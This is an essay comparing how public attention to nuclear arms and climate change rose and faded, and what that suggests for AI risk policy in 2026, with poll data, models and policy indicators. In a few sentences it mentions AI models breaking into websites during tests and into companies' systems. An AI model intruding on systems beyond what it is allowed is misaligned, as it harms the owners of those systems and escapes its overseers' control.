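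The campaign began to fade in 1984. That year Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate, supported a freeze and lost 49 states. In 1987 the freeze organization merged with SANE. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When the Left Turned Its Back on Nuclear Disarmament* describes the years since as another long period of apathy, like the one Boyer wrote about. In December 1987, long after the protest crowds had gone, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

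### Whether the campaign helped bring about arms control

The best case that protest influenced American policy comes from political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's 1998 book *Domestic Society and International Cooperation*. Knopf used statistics and case studies to check whether the United States became more willing to negotiate with the Soviet Union when peace movements were active, and compared this with other explanations. Protest could work in three ways: by threatening a president's support among voters, by strengthening the members of Congress who wanted talks, and by giving officials ideas they could use in internal arguments.

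Reagan's first term gives this some support. The administration initially wanted to rearm before it negotiated, and put off talks on long-range weapons during 1981. In May 1982, as the freeze campaign was spreading, Reagan proposed deep cuts in those weapons. Talks opened at the end of June, less than three weeks after the march in New York. White House officials regarded the campaign as a serious threat and worked to defeat it and take over its message.

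Knopf's evidence is about whether the United States would negotiate. A treaty also required Soviet agreement, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983, when American missiles started to arrive in Europe. The talks made progress only after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles also include limits on American missile defence, and the two countries signed a treaty ten months later. A campaign in Vermont probably did not cause this change in the Soviet position.

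Other historians give the credit to Reagan, who disliked nuclear weapons far more than most of his advisers did. He gave a friendlier speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took office, so Soviet change can't explain everything. But 1984 was also an election year, and either dislike of nuclear weapons or worry about voters would have led him to give that speech. Most of the evidence on his motives is ambiguous in the same way.

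The argument that freeze campaigners would find most uncomfortable is that the INF Treaty came about because their campaign failed. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles in place and kept the American ones out of Europe, so Reagan would have had nothing to trade. Supporters can answer that Western governments offered to give up the whole class of missiles because of protest, especially in West Germany and Britain. Both can be right, since protest gave Western governments a political reason to make the offer and the American deployment gave the Soviet Union a reason to accept it.

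The sociologist David Meyer makes a much smaller claim than Peace Magazine does in its title, and a more convincing one. He says committed activists have occasionally drawn wider public attention to nuclear weapons and forced officials to respond, and that the resulting reforms sometimes made the world a little less dangerous. He calls these "modest wins" and says they took extraordinary effort. In the case of the freeze, talks probably began sooner, and the president had to sound as though he wanted them to succeed.

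### Defence spending during the Reagan build-up

Polls on defence spending from the same years provide a test of Wlezien's thermostat model. In January 1981, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran, 51% of Americans told Gallup that the country was spending too little on defence and 15% that it was spending too much. By November 1982, 16% said too little and 41% too much, so net support for more spending had fallen from 36 points to −25.

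Congress had increased defence appropriations by roughly 12% after inflation in each of two budgets. On Wlezien's estimates (2.7 points off net support for each 1%, against a yearly drift of 11.5 points upward), that should have lowered net support by about 42 points:

2 × (11.5 − 2.7 × 12) ≈ −42

The actual drop was 61. The calculation came reasonably close, considering that it mixes Gallup's poll with an estimate from the General Social Survey. The shock of Afghanistan was wearing off, which would also have lowered the preferred level of spending, and a deep recession gave people other uses for the money.

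Wlezien published the thermostatic model in 1995 using data that included the build-up, so the model didn't predict it. The estimate doesn't depend on these two years, but a sceptic could fairly ask for a test on a build-up that happened after the model was published.

If the thermostatic model is right, the nuclear freeze was popular partly because the government was building so many weapons, and Americans need not have become more dovish. Surveys from the four decades after Hiroshima suggest that most people's beliefs about nuclear war changed very little, while interest in the subject rose and fell.

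The thermostat model has more trouble explaining the end of the freeze campaign. In April 1987, 44% of Americans still said the country was spending too much on defence, and 14% said too little. Net support for higher spending was −30, slightly lower than at the height of the freeze. People still wanted lower spending and hadn't got it, but they had stopped marching. This was a change in attention, and the thermostat model doesn't predict when such changes happen.

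### From peak attention to agreement

| Agreement | Signed | Earlier high point of attention | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 1959, when 64% named war as the most urgent problem | About 4 years |
| SALT I | May 1972 | None nearby; 2% named nuclear war in 1969 | – |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1982, the march in New York | 5½ years |
| START I | July 1991 | The same march | 9 years |

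These gaps are rough. There are too few polls to say when attention peaked in the first wave, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened leaders on both sides only ten months before the test ban. SALT I put the first limits on the two countries' missiles. Boyer found that even the argument over missile defence that preceded it stayed mostly among strategists, a few columnists and a small group of arms control specialists. Two governments that both want a deal can apparently reach one with very little public attention.

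The same gap after the summer of 2026 would put an AI treaty in early 2032. For public attention to still have an effect by then, it would have to produce something that lasts, such as talks that had already started or officials whose job was to continue them. The missiles also changed little between 1982 and 1987, whereas the AI systems of 2026 would be obsolete by the time anyone signed an agreement, so negotiators would have to write rules for systems that did not exist yet.

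The test ban is probably the part of this history that should worry AI negotiators most. It removed the harm people could see but let the more dangerous activity continue. An AI agreement could do the same if it stopped models from breaking into real websites during tests, which makes the news, but let companies keep building systems that nobody knew how to control.

As a public issue, nuclear weapons had an advantage that AI lacks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* points out that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that in 1983 many millions of people remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. An AI catastrophe has no such precedent. Governments also owned nuclear weapons and gained nothing from selling them to the public, whereas private companies build AI and many voters use it at work.

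In that respect AI is more like nuclear power, since both promise profits, have government support and face objections from people who live near the buildings. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the 1979 accident to consider how Americans would react if AI caused visible but limited damage. It suggests that people who want better AI policy should try to shape the media environment beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction. The history of Three Mile Island gives this idea some support. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, opened 12 days before the accident and followed a decade of critical coverage of nuclear power.

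The nuclear industry was already in trouble when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Orders for new reactors had collapsed four years earlier, and utilities had other reasons to stop building them. AI companies in 2026, by contrast, are expanding as fast as they can get chips and electricity. A similar AI accident might lead to just as many hearings and new rules, but people with money to lose would resist them far more.

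## Climate change

Climate change has more in common with AI risk than nuclear weapons do. Private companies cause much of the problem by selling things people want, most of the feared damage lies in the future, and no country can prevent it alone. Attention to climate change has surged three times since 1988, and Gallup has asked Americans much the same question about it since 1989, so researchers can compare one revival with another.

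### Three waves of attention

Environmental groups knew about global warming long before most people did. According to Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics, organizations such as the Sierra Club had been aware of it since the early 1970s but did little because it did not seem like an issue that would get citizens to act.

Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argued that scientists' warnings had attracted little attention until the hot, dry summer of 1988, when people were frightened by a drought they could see for themselves. As the drought receded, the public became less receptive to the same warnings. The environmental writer Donella Meadows (1995) dated the first backlash stories to 1991, three years after the surge in attention began. By her account, the surge that followed the first Earth Day in 1970 had lasted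 almost a decade.

The fading of a scare fits the timing better than Downs's explanation, which is that the public loses interest once it learns what a solution would cost. By 1991 hardly anyone had asked Americans to pay more for energy to slow global warming. Ungar also expected such scares to matter for future problems with new technologies.

Attention surged again in 2006 with Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* and stayed high until the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. The latest surge began in 2018, when schoolchildren started striking over climate policy and a UN scientific panel described the effects of 1.5°C of warming. It peaked with the Glasgow conference in late 2021.

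The Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) ranks the years since 2004 by the amount of coverage worldwide. The top four were 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2019, followed by 2007 and 2009.

The pandemic interrupted the latest wave without ending it. Mooney (2025), in *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, shows that coverage in five leading American newspapers dived when Covid-19 arrived and then recovered to a new peak. This is what Hilgartner and Bosk's competition between issues would predict, since attention returned once the competitor weakened. (The organizers had postponed the Glasgow conference by a year, which probably made the peak higher.)

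Global coverage of climate change was 38% lower in 2025 than in 2021. In the first eight months of 2026 it was 25% lower than in the same months of 2025, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *Windfall war profits* (2026). These are raw counts of articles that mention "climate change" or "global warming", so they would also fall if newspapers published less or used other words. But climate change's share of all American online news also fell, from 2.4% in 2021 to 1.3% in 2025, according to Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026). Meanwhile, Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* (2026) found that AI stayed at around 10% of coverage in more than 1,600 English-language outlets.

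In CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026), Max Boykoff, who leads the Observatory's count, gave several reasons for the decline, including newsroom cuts, the volume of news from the Trump administration and editors' sense that readers are tired of the subject. The last resembles Downs's account of boredom, but the counts cannot separate its effect from those of the other causes.

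The weather is a poor explanation for changes in coverage of climate change. In the summer of 2026, extreme heat killed about 25,000 Europeans. Coverage in the European Union that August was a third higher than a year before, but worldwide coverage was slightly lower.

American concern stayed high as coverage fell. Jeffrey Jones (2026) reported in *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* that 44% of adults worried "a great deal" about global warming in March 2026, close to the record of 46% in 2020. Yet only 1% named the environment, pollution or climate change as the most important problem in Gallup's September poll, the same as in every month since April. The gap between worry and priority therefore exists for climate change as well as AI.

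### Whether attention and concern settled higher

Media coverage has so far stayed above its earlier level, as Downs predicted. Although 2025 was a weak year, it ranked tenth in the Observatory's series, ahead of every year from 2010 to 2018. If coverage keeps falling as it did in early 2026, it could soon return to that earlier level.

Concern fits less well. Gallup's *In U.S., Concerns About Global Warming Stable at Lower Levels* (2011) reports that 50% of Americans worried a great deal or a fair amount about global warming in 1997, and 51% in 2011. The share was also 51% in 2004, according to RealClearMarkets' *Americans' Worries About Global Warming Up* (2012), so the large wave of 2006 to 2009 left concern where it had started. Concern did settle higher after the latest wave, averaging 61% over 2023 and 2024 in Gallup's later figures (2024).

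The highest reading, 72%, came in 2000, when newspapers covered the subject much less than they would in 2007.

Each wave also left institutions behind. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science, and in 1992 they agreed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty behind all later climate talks. The panel's reports of 2007 and 2018 helped bring the issue back to public attention, much as Downs's critics would expect. Britain's Climate Change Committee, which checks whether the government is meeting its targets, dates from 2008, and the EU passed a climate law in 2021.

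Such bodies do not always sustain the attention that created them. Journalists launched Covering Climate Now in 2019 to end what they called the media's climate silence. The group's *A Burning House, a Quiet Media, a Silenced Majority* (2026) reported that much of the media had gone quiet again and that the *Washington Post* had gutted its climate team. The Trump administration also decided to withdraw the United States from both the scientific panel and the Framework Convention, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026).

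### What moved American concern from 2002 to 2010

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012) is the most thorough attempt to explain one of these waves. No pollster had asked about climate change every few months, so Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern, using a method developed by James Stimson. The method compares answers to each question only with earlier answers to the same question. If agreement with one question rises from 60% to 66% and agreement with a differently worded one rises from 40% to 44%, both have grown by a tenth, so the index rises by about a tenth.

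They then tested which of several influences rose and fell with the index.

| Possible influence | What the researchers measured | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Elite cues | Statements by both parties in Congress, votes, hearings | Largest single factor |
| Economy and war | Unemployment, GDP, oil prices, war deaths | Large for the economy; war also lowered concern |
| Media coverage | Television news, the *New York Times*, three news magazines | Important, but mostly a product of elite cues and the economy |
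| Advocacy | Environmental and conservative magazines, mentions of Gore's film | Little, except for the film |
| Scientific information | Journal articles, popular science magazines, major reports | Slight |
| Extreme weather | Heat, heavy rain, drought | None |

In *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, Brulle and Jenkins (2012) trace the wave of public concern through elite cues, which are signals from politicians and other prominent people about what their supporters should think. According to their summary, Gore's film raised concern strongly but briefly. Republicans then began to question the seriousness of the problem in 2007, and concern declined. It rose again in 2009 while House Democrats were pushing a climate bill, then fell sharply when Republicans and conservatives campaigned against the Senate version.

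The model as a whole explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, a figure quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had only 36 quarters of data and roughly half as many candidate measures, which makes a close fit fairly easy to get. Their media measure also left out cable channels such as Fox News, where many Republicans would have heard the cues.

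A more serious problem, reported in a footnote, is that none of the other influences remained statistically significant when the researchers added the previous quarter's concern to the model. They defended leaving it out by citing work showing that including it can hide real effects when the other influences follow trends of their own. This argument is reasonable, but the ranking in the table depends on a disputed choice.

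The finding on weather is also less settled than it looks. An analysis that extended the series to 2013 and used a different statistical method found that weather did affect overall concern. But when Carmichael and colleagues (2017) looked at the parties separately, they found that extreme weather did not increase concern among Democrats or Republicans.

Causation could also run the other way. Republican politicians may have attacked climate policy more often because they saw that voters were losing interest in it.

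### The recession

Some researchers attribute the fall in concern after 2008 mostly to the economy. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched online for "global warming" less and were less likely to think it was happening. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued that economic insecurity explained the timing of the decline better than partisanship, the media or the weather.

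Climate change faced extreme competition for attention in February 2009, when 86% of Americans named an economic issue as the country's most important problem, compared with 31% in September 2026. In Pew polls cited by Legal Planet's *Public Focus on Climate Change Slow to Develop, Hard to Sustain* (2009), the share who saw solid evidence of warming also fell across party lines between 2006 and 2009, from 91% to 75% among Democrats, from 79% to 53% among independents and from 59% to 35% among Republicans. Republican attacks are unlikely to explain the 16-point drop among Democrats.

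Concern about other environmental problems had also fallen. Jeffrey Jones (2012) reported in *U.S. worry about water, air pollution at historic lows* that by 2012 the shares of Americans who worried a great deal about air pollution and about polluted drinking water were at record lows, both more than 20 percentage points below their 2000 levels. Arguments about climate science are unlikely to have reduced worry about drinking water. A general cause such as the recession might have, although cleaner air could account for part of the drop.

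The case for elite cues is stronger on what people believed. Jones and Saad's *Gallup Poll Social Series* (2011) has the figures. Between March 2008 and March 2010, the share of Americans who thought the news exaggerated global warming rose from 35% to 48%, and the share who thought most scientists believed in it fell from 65% to 52%. Losing a job gives people a reason to put climate change aside, but no obvious new information about scientists. (They may still have found it easier to doubt a problem they felt they could no longer afford to fix.)

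Researchers at Yale followed 1,043 people from 2008 to 2011 and compared places that the recession hit hard with places it hit less. According to NCEL, an organization of environmental legislators, they found no link between local economic decline and changes in people's views on climate. People's views did shift along with the environmental voting record of their representative in Congress. This is good evidence against the idea that local hardship changed people's minds, but a comparison between places cannot detect the effect of national economic news, which everyone saw.

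The recession probably caused much of the initial fall in concern about global warming, in every party, but it does not explain why concern stayed low for so long afterwards. In 2007, 41% of Americans worried a great deal about global warming. By March 2015 unemployment had fallen from a peak of 10% to about 5.5%, yet only 32% of Americans worried a great deal, according to The Washington Times (2015).

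### American climate laws

Congress has twice come close to passing a major climate law, and it passed one after the design changed. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill that would have capped national emissions and made companies hold permits for them. Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010 without a vote, although Democrats held nearly 60 of the 100 seats. In August 2022, with only 50 seats and the vice-president's deciding vote, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which offered roughly $370 billion over ten years, mainly in tax credits for clean energy and electric cars.

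Two features of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act mattered more than public attention. Budget rules protected it from a filibuster, so it needed only a simple majority in the Senate instead of 60 votes. It also paid people to cut emissions instead of charging them for pollution, so voters did not face the costs that Downs thought would discourage them. Its supporters talked about factories, energy bills and competition with China at least as much as about the climate. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the law had a new policy image and faced less institutional friction, and the jump in spending was large enough to count as a punctuation.

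The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was not followed by a long period of stable policy. In July 2025 a Republican Congress ended its tax credits for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, with the vice-president breaking a tie in the Senate, as in 2022. Credits for nuclear power and batteries largely survived. Eighteen House Republicans, many with new factories in their districts, had asked their leaders in 2024 not to repeal all the credits, but nearly all of those still in office voted for the 2025 law. Three years may have been too short for the 2022 law's beneficiaries to become strong enough to protect it.

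The best long series for the thermostat model is Gallup's measure of the share of Americans who worry "a great deal" about climate change. The readings for 2004 to 2010 come from The Journalist's Resource.

| Year | President | Worry a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Bush (Republican) | 26% |
| 2007 | Bush (Republican) | 41% |
| 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 28% |
| 2015 | Obama (Democrat) | 32% |
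| 2017 | Trump (Republican) | 45% |
| 2020 | Trump (Republican) | 46% |
| 2023–24 | Biden (Democrat) | 40% |
| 2026 | Trump (Republican) | 44% |

Apart from 2004, worry was higher under Republican presidents. The dip after the 2022 law and the rise after its partial repeal look thermostatic. Gallup suggested that the change in policy might explain why concern was near its record in 2026. But these moves of four to six points are not much larger than the polls' margins of error, and the question measures worry rather than demand for policy.

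The other readings fit a response to the president's party better than a response to policy. Concern fell sharply by 2010 although the climate bill had not passed. It reached 45% in March 2017, a few weeks after Trump took office and before he announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement. Some of that rise came before the election, since Gallup had recorded 37% a year earlier. This pattern is close to what Coggins and colleagues call the implied thermostatic model.

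Climate policy may also be a hard case for the thermostatic model. In 2005, Johnson and colleagues found that concern about water pollution in American states fell when policy came with an actual improvement in water quality. Voters cannot see for themselves whether a climate law is working.

### From Kyoto to Glasgow

The two best-known climate agreements did not follow peaks in attention.

| Meeting | Result | Attention or concern at the time |
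|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Framework Convention | After the backlash that began in 1991 |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Binding targets for rich countries | 50% of Americans worried, the lowest in Gallup's series |
| Copenhagen, 2009 | A short accord with no legal force | Sixth-highest year of coverage since 2004 |
| Paris, 2015 | A treaty under which countries set their own targets | Not among the ten highest years |
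| Glasgow, 2021 | A pact within the Paris Agreement, but no new treaty | Highest year of coverage |

The meetings held in the years with the most coverage produced the weaker results. Five meetings are too few to suggest that publicity does harm, and big conferences attract reporters whatever they achieve, so the talks themselves caused some of the coverage. The poll figures are also American, while European governments were often the ones pressing for a deal.

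The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement came when they did mainly because of deadlines set in the negotiations. The members of the Framework Convention agreed in 1995 to finish a protocol by 1997, and in 2011 to finish a new agreement by 2015. An understanding between the United States and China in November 2014 then removed one of the main obstacles to the Paris Agreement. The public alarm of 1988 was long over by then, but it had helped create a treaty whose members met every year and set themselves deadlines.

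Regular talks did not keep the United States committed to their results. The Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against the kind of terms that negotiators accepted at Kyoto five months later, and the country never ratified the protocol. It joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump and rejoined under Biden in 2021. Trump withdrew the country again four years later, so any foreign government that had expected Biden's reversal to last was wrong.

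### How a shared concern became a party division

In the early 2000s, most Republicans, Democrats and independents agreed that human activity was the main cause of global warming. By 2026, 90% of Democrats, 65% of independents and 28% of Republicans thought so, according to Global Government Forum.

The arguments that Republicans later took up were available well before the split. In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, McCright and Dunlap (2000) found that conservative think tanks argued in their 1990s publications that the evidence for global warming was weak, that a warmer climate would bring benefits and that the proposed remedies would do more harm than good. But in 2008 the Republicans nominated John McCain, whom Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale described to Axios (2018) as a "climate champion". Republican belief that climate change was happening peaked during that campaign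 and then fell 14% by 2010.

Researchers disagree about which party's politicians did more to divide the public. Brulle and Jenkins emphasize the Republican campaign against climate legislation. Merkley and Stecula, in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republican voters were also reacting against the Democrats they saw in the news calling for action. If they are right, Gore's film could have raised concern at first but made the issue more partisan over time.

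The evidence that politicians shaped opinion on climate change is fairly strong. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two subjects on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Conservatives who followed the news more closely were more sceptical about climate change, but following the news made no difference to their views on evolution, which politicians seldom argue about. If conservative values alone produced the doubts, the effect of following the news should not have differed between the two subjects.

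Democrats and independents have become more worried about climate change, while Republicans have become less worried. On average, 49% of Democrats worried a great deal between 2009 and 2016, compared with 69% since 2017. Over the same periods, the average rose from 29% to 45% among independents and fell from 15% to 11% among Republicans, with 6% of Republicans worried a great deal in 2026. National concern can therefore be near its record high while Republican concern is at its lowest.

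The division between the parties has been stable. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that the gap has never been less than 51 points in the decade that Pew has asked how much the federal government should do about global warming. In 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted more federal policy. The gap might eventually narrow, since nearly half of Republicans and Republican leaners under 30 said the country was doing too little, compared with 21% of those over 50. Until it does, people will mostly hear about heatwaves and scientific reports through politicians they already trust or distrust, and climate law will depend on who won the last election.

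Democrats have been more worried than Republicans about climate change under presidents of both parties. On AI, the more worried party has so far been the one without the presidency. If Democrats remain more worried about AI than Republicans after a Democrat next becomes president, that would be the clearest sign that AI has come to divide Americans as climate change does.

Pollsters could look for earlier signs. If the people who follow politics most closely were also the most divided on AI, as Tesler's findings suggest they would be, they would probably be learning their positions from party leaders. It would also be a bad sign if Republicans and Democrats began to disagree about facts, such as whether AI models broke into companies' systems in 2026, and not just about policy. Congress may provide the first evidence. Senators from both parties rejected the freeze on state AI laws, but a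 major AI safety bill that passed or failed on a party-line vote in 2027 would look much more like the climate votes of 2009 and 2022.

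## Indicators of a lasting reversal

If priorities on AI have reversed, governments and leading figures will give something up to limit the risk. Much of the evidence people usually cite for a reversal, such as heavy news coverage and polls that show public worry, would look the same if concern had merely persisted.

### Why high concern and heavy coverage prove little

An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one of them. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a reversal has begun and an 80% chance that concern is merely persisting. A new poll shows that most people are worried about AI. The official would expect such a poll 95% of the time in a reversal and 90% of the time otherwise. To update, the official multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two figures:

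new odds = old odds × P(observation if reversal) ÷ P(observation if persistence)

The odds rise from 0.25 to 0.26, and the probability of a reversal from 20% to 21%. A stronger indicator would be the government holding back a domestic company's model on safety grounds while a foreign rival releases an equivalent. If the official gives this a 40% chance of happening within a year in a reversal and a 2% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio is 20 and the probability rises from 20% to 83%.

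These percentages are invented, but history also suggests that the level of concern barely distinguishes the two outcomes. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI throughout 2024 and 2025, while their leaders were turning towards competition. Worry about climate change was near its record in 2026, a year after the United States began to leave the Paris Agreement again. A burst of coverage is no better as an indicator. The StarLink story brought record coverage of plant biotechnology but hardly any new rules, and the climate conference held in the year of heaviest coverage ended without a new treaty.

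Not seeing a strong signal is weaker evidence than seeing one. If the year passes and the government has not held anything back, the official's probability falls only from 20% to 13%, because a real reversal could easily take longer than a year to produce such a decision.

### Eight indicators, from strongest to weakest

| Indicator | If priorities reverse | If concern merely persists | End of 2025 | Latest reading |
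|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer of authority | A public body can stop a model's release, and does so when rivals don't wait | Testing stays voluntary, or the body waives its rules | No US body has this power | Still none |
| Binding international terms | Limits on the most powerful systems, with inspections | Declarations without legal force | None | None |
| New agencies and budgets | A safety agency with a legal basis and growing funds | Small bodies that a president can redirect | No new US safety agency | None; dozens of AI bills in Congress |
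| Costly statements | Leaders accept losses that their rivals don't share | Leaders call for caution, or for rules that bind everyone | Leaders talk mostly about the race | Several company heads back a slower pace |
| Attention between events | Settles well above its old level in quiet months | Returns to its old level | 7% put AI among the top five priorities | 21% in October 2026, after a run of incidents |
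| Party division | Stays small after Congress votes on AI | Small while neither party acts, or wide | 1-point gap in concern (June) | 7-point gap (June 2026) |
| Demand for regulation after a visible policy change | Falls only partly after a strict law | Falls sharply after a token law | 60% want more | 66% want more; no strict federal law to react to |
| Unprompted naming as the top problem | Rises to several percent and stays there | Stays around 1% | 1% | 1% in September 2026 |

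The figures on priorities and demand for regulation come from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives. The figures on party division come from Pew, and those on unprompted naming come from Gallup.

The order of these indicators is a matter of judgement. Regulatory authority ranks above treaties because a government can sign a treaty that barely constrains it. The 1963 test ban was binding, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept developing their weapons through underground tests. By contrast, when a regulator holds back a domestic model, the country immediately gives up some speed in AI development.

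Authority can also move to a weaker institution. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal that would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. Writing the programmes into law would make them harder for a president to cancel, but overriding state laws would take authority from the states, where supporters of regulation have done best. Such a law would count towards a reversal only if a federal body could stop a company from releasing a model.

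New agencies are much better evidence than new bills, which are easy to introduce. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. A day later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump still opposed regulation. The midterms have since changed who will run Congress, but Trump will still decide whether to sign its bills.

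An agency's budget is a better indicator of priorities than its existence, because Congress has to renew the money every year. Like the Office of Economic Opportunity in 1972, a testing institute could survive on too little money. It could still have a website and a director but too few staff to examine the models that companies release.

### Statements that carry a cost

A statement is a weak signal when someone who didn't mean it would say the same thing. That is less likely when the speaker loses something by making the statement or keeping to it, such as sales, votes or a lead over a rival.

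In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must also slow the rate at which they improve their models. This was a real change from Anthropic's earlier approach, which he described as a middle way in which a company could build carefully, succeed commercially and push others to compete on safety. But in the essay he committed Anthropic to a modest sacrifice at most, promising that progress would "still seem fast".

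It is hard to say whether the call even hurt Anthropic. According to Karpf, the company had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. Investors could value the company less because its chief executive wants slower growth, or they could take his warning as an advertisement for how powerful its models are.

Other people's responses are more informative. Sam Altman and Elon Musk reacted favourably to the September essay, which argued for a slower pace and offered a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Amodei's November proposals for legislation met a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post for the conservative magazine National Review. Support may have weakened as binding limits came closer, but the November critics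 may not have been the people who welcomed the September plan.

Amodei's November essay also has a section on voluntary steps Anthropic took towards its own proposals. If such steps are expensive, they are better evidence than any proposal, because one company bears the cost while its rivals carry on. The most convincing case would be a company that withholds a finished model for months because of a safety problem while a competitor sells one just as good.

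The equivalent for a politician is a vote that angers supporters. A senator whose state is counting on AI companies for jobs would take a real risk by voting to let a regulator delay their products, while one whose state has banned data centres loses nothing by criticizing the companies.

### How attention fades after a shock

Attention usually falls quickly after a shock and then levels off. A simple model of this is

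A(t) = F + (P − F)e^(−kt)

Here A is attention t months after the peak, P is attention at the peak, F is the level at which attention settles, and k determines how fast it falls. In a lasting reversal, F should be well above the level of attention before the shock.

Suppose a newspaper published 10 articles a month about AI risk before a serious incident and 100 in the month after. The table shows two ways coverage could then decline.

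| Months after the peak | Fading: F = 10, k = 0.3 | Lasting: F = 40, k = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 77 | 68 |
| 3 | 47 | 46 |
| 6 | 25 | 41 |
| 12 | 12 | 40 |

After three months, the two newspapers' article counts differ by one. After twelve, one newspaper's coverage has almost returned to its starting level, while the other publishes four times as much as before the incident. Coverage at the second newspaper fell faster in the first month, so a prediction based on that month would have been wrong about which newspaper's coverage would last.

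Early December 2026 is about three months after Anthropic's last disclosure of the summer and Amodei's call for a slowdown. If attention behaves even roughly as it does in this example, early December is the worst time to judge whether the revival will last.

Research on online attention supports the general shape, but interest in a single event fades much faster than in the example. *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention* (García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes fell exponentially after the peak, and that this first phase usually ended within three to ten days. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) found that most hurricane hashtags lost half their volume in a day or two.

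At that rate, almost no attention would be left after a month. So attention that is still high after three months must come mainly from something other than the original event, such as new incidents, hearings or an argument about what to do. One hurricane stayed in the news long after it passed because a state governor was fighting the Obama administration over the size of a recovery package.

A worse incident would not necessarily hold attention for longer. Among crashes that killed more than about 40 people, deadlier ones drew more visitors to the English Wikipedia at the peak. But García-Gavilanes and colleagues found no link between the number of deaths and how fast interest declined. In the model's terms, a more serious accident raised P without slowing the initial fall. (Plane crashes seldom start a long political argument, so an AI accident could differ.)

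The same study suggests that one accident may not alarm several countries at once. After accounting for deaths, a crash involving a North American airline drew about 50 times as much attention from English Wikipedia readers as one involving an African airline. Crashes involving Latin American airlines drew the most attention from readers of the Spanish edition. An AI accident in Shanghai might likewise draw little attention in Washington, and vice versa.

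The formula also assumes a floor. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022), a study of Wikipedia page views for five kinds of event, found that views fell exponentially for 10 or 11 days and then followed a power law, continuing to fall but ever more slowly. After a few months, such a slow decline can easily be mistaken for a floor. If attention declined in proportion to 1/t, for example, 47 articles in the third month would become 12 in the twelfth, the same as in the fading case.

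The study also found a small revival of interest about 365 days after an event, possibly because of anniversaries. A count taken exactly a year after the summer of 2026 might therefore be misleadingly high. An average over several quiet months would be safer.

New policy can raise the baseline level of attention to AI risk by giving journalists something to report. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, the main peaks in the misinformation category of *Wall Street Journal* coverage came mostly from policy news, including the EU's AI Act, executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. The paper's method did not produce a separate series for news about unsafe or failing AI systems, the category closest to loss of control, so tracking attention to catastrophic risk in 2027 will require counting those articles separately.

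Polls that ask people to choose several priorities are the best available measure of public attention. Navigator Research asks Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. This 14-point rise is far too large to be sampling error. By October, AI was level with crime and taxes, though well behind inflation, which 61% chose.

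This is the strongest evidence so far that the revival reached the public and not just the industry. But most of the rise came between August and October, during a run of incidents and an election campaign, and we would see that pattern whether the surge was going to fade or last.

### Why movement around 1% cannot be read

Gallup's question about the most important problem is much less useful, because so few people name technology that sampling error hides any change. For a simple random sample, the standard error of a percentage is

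SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

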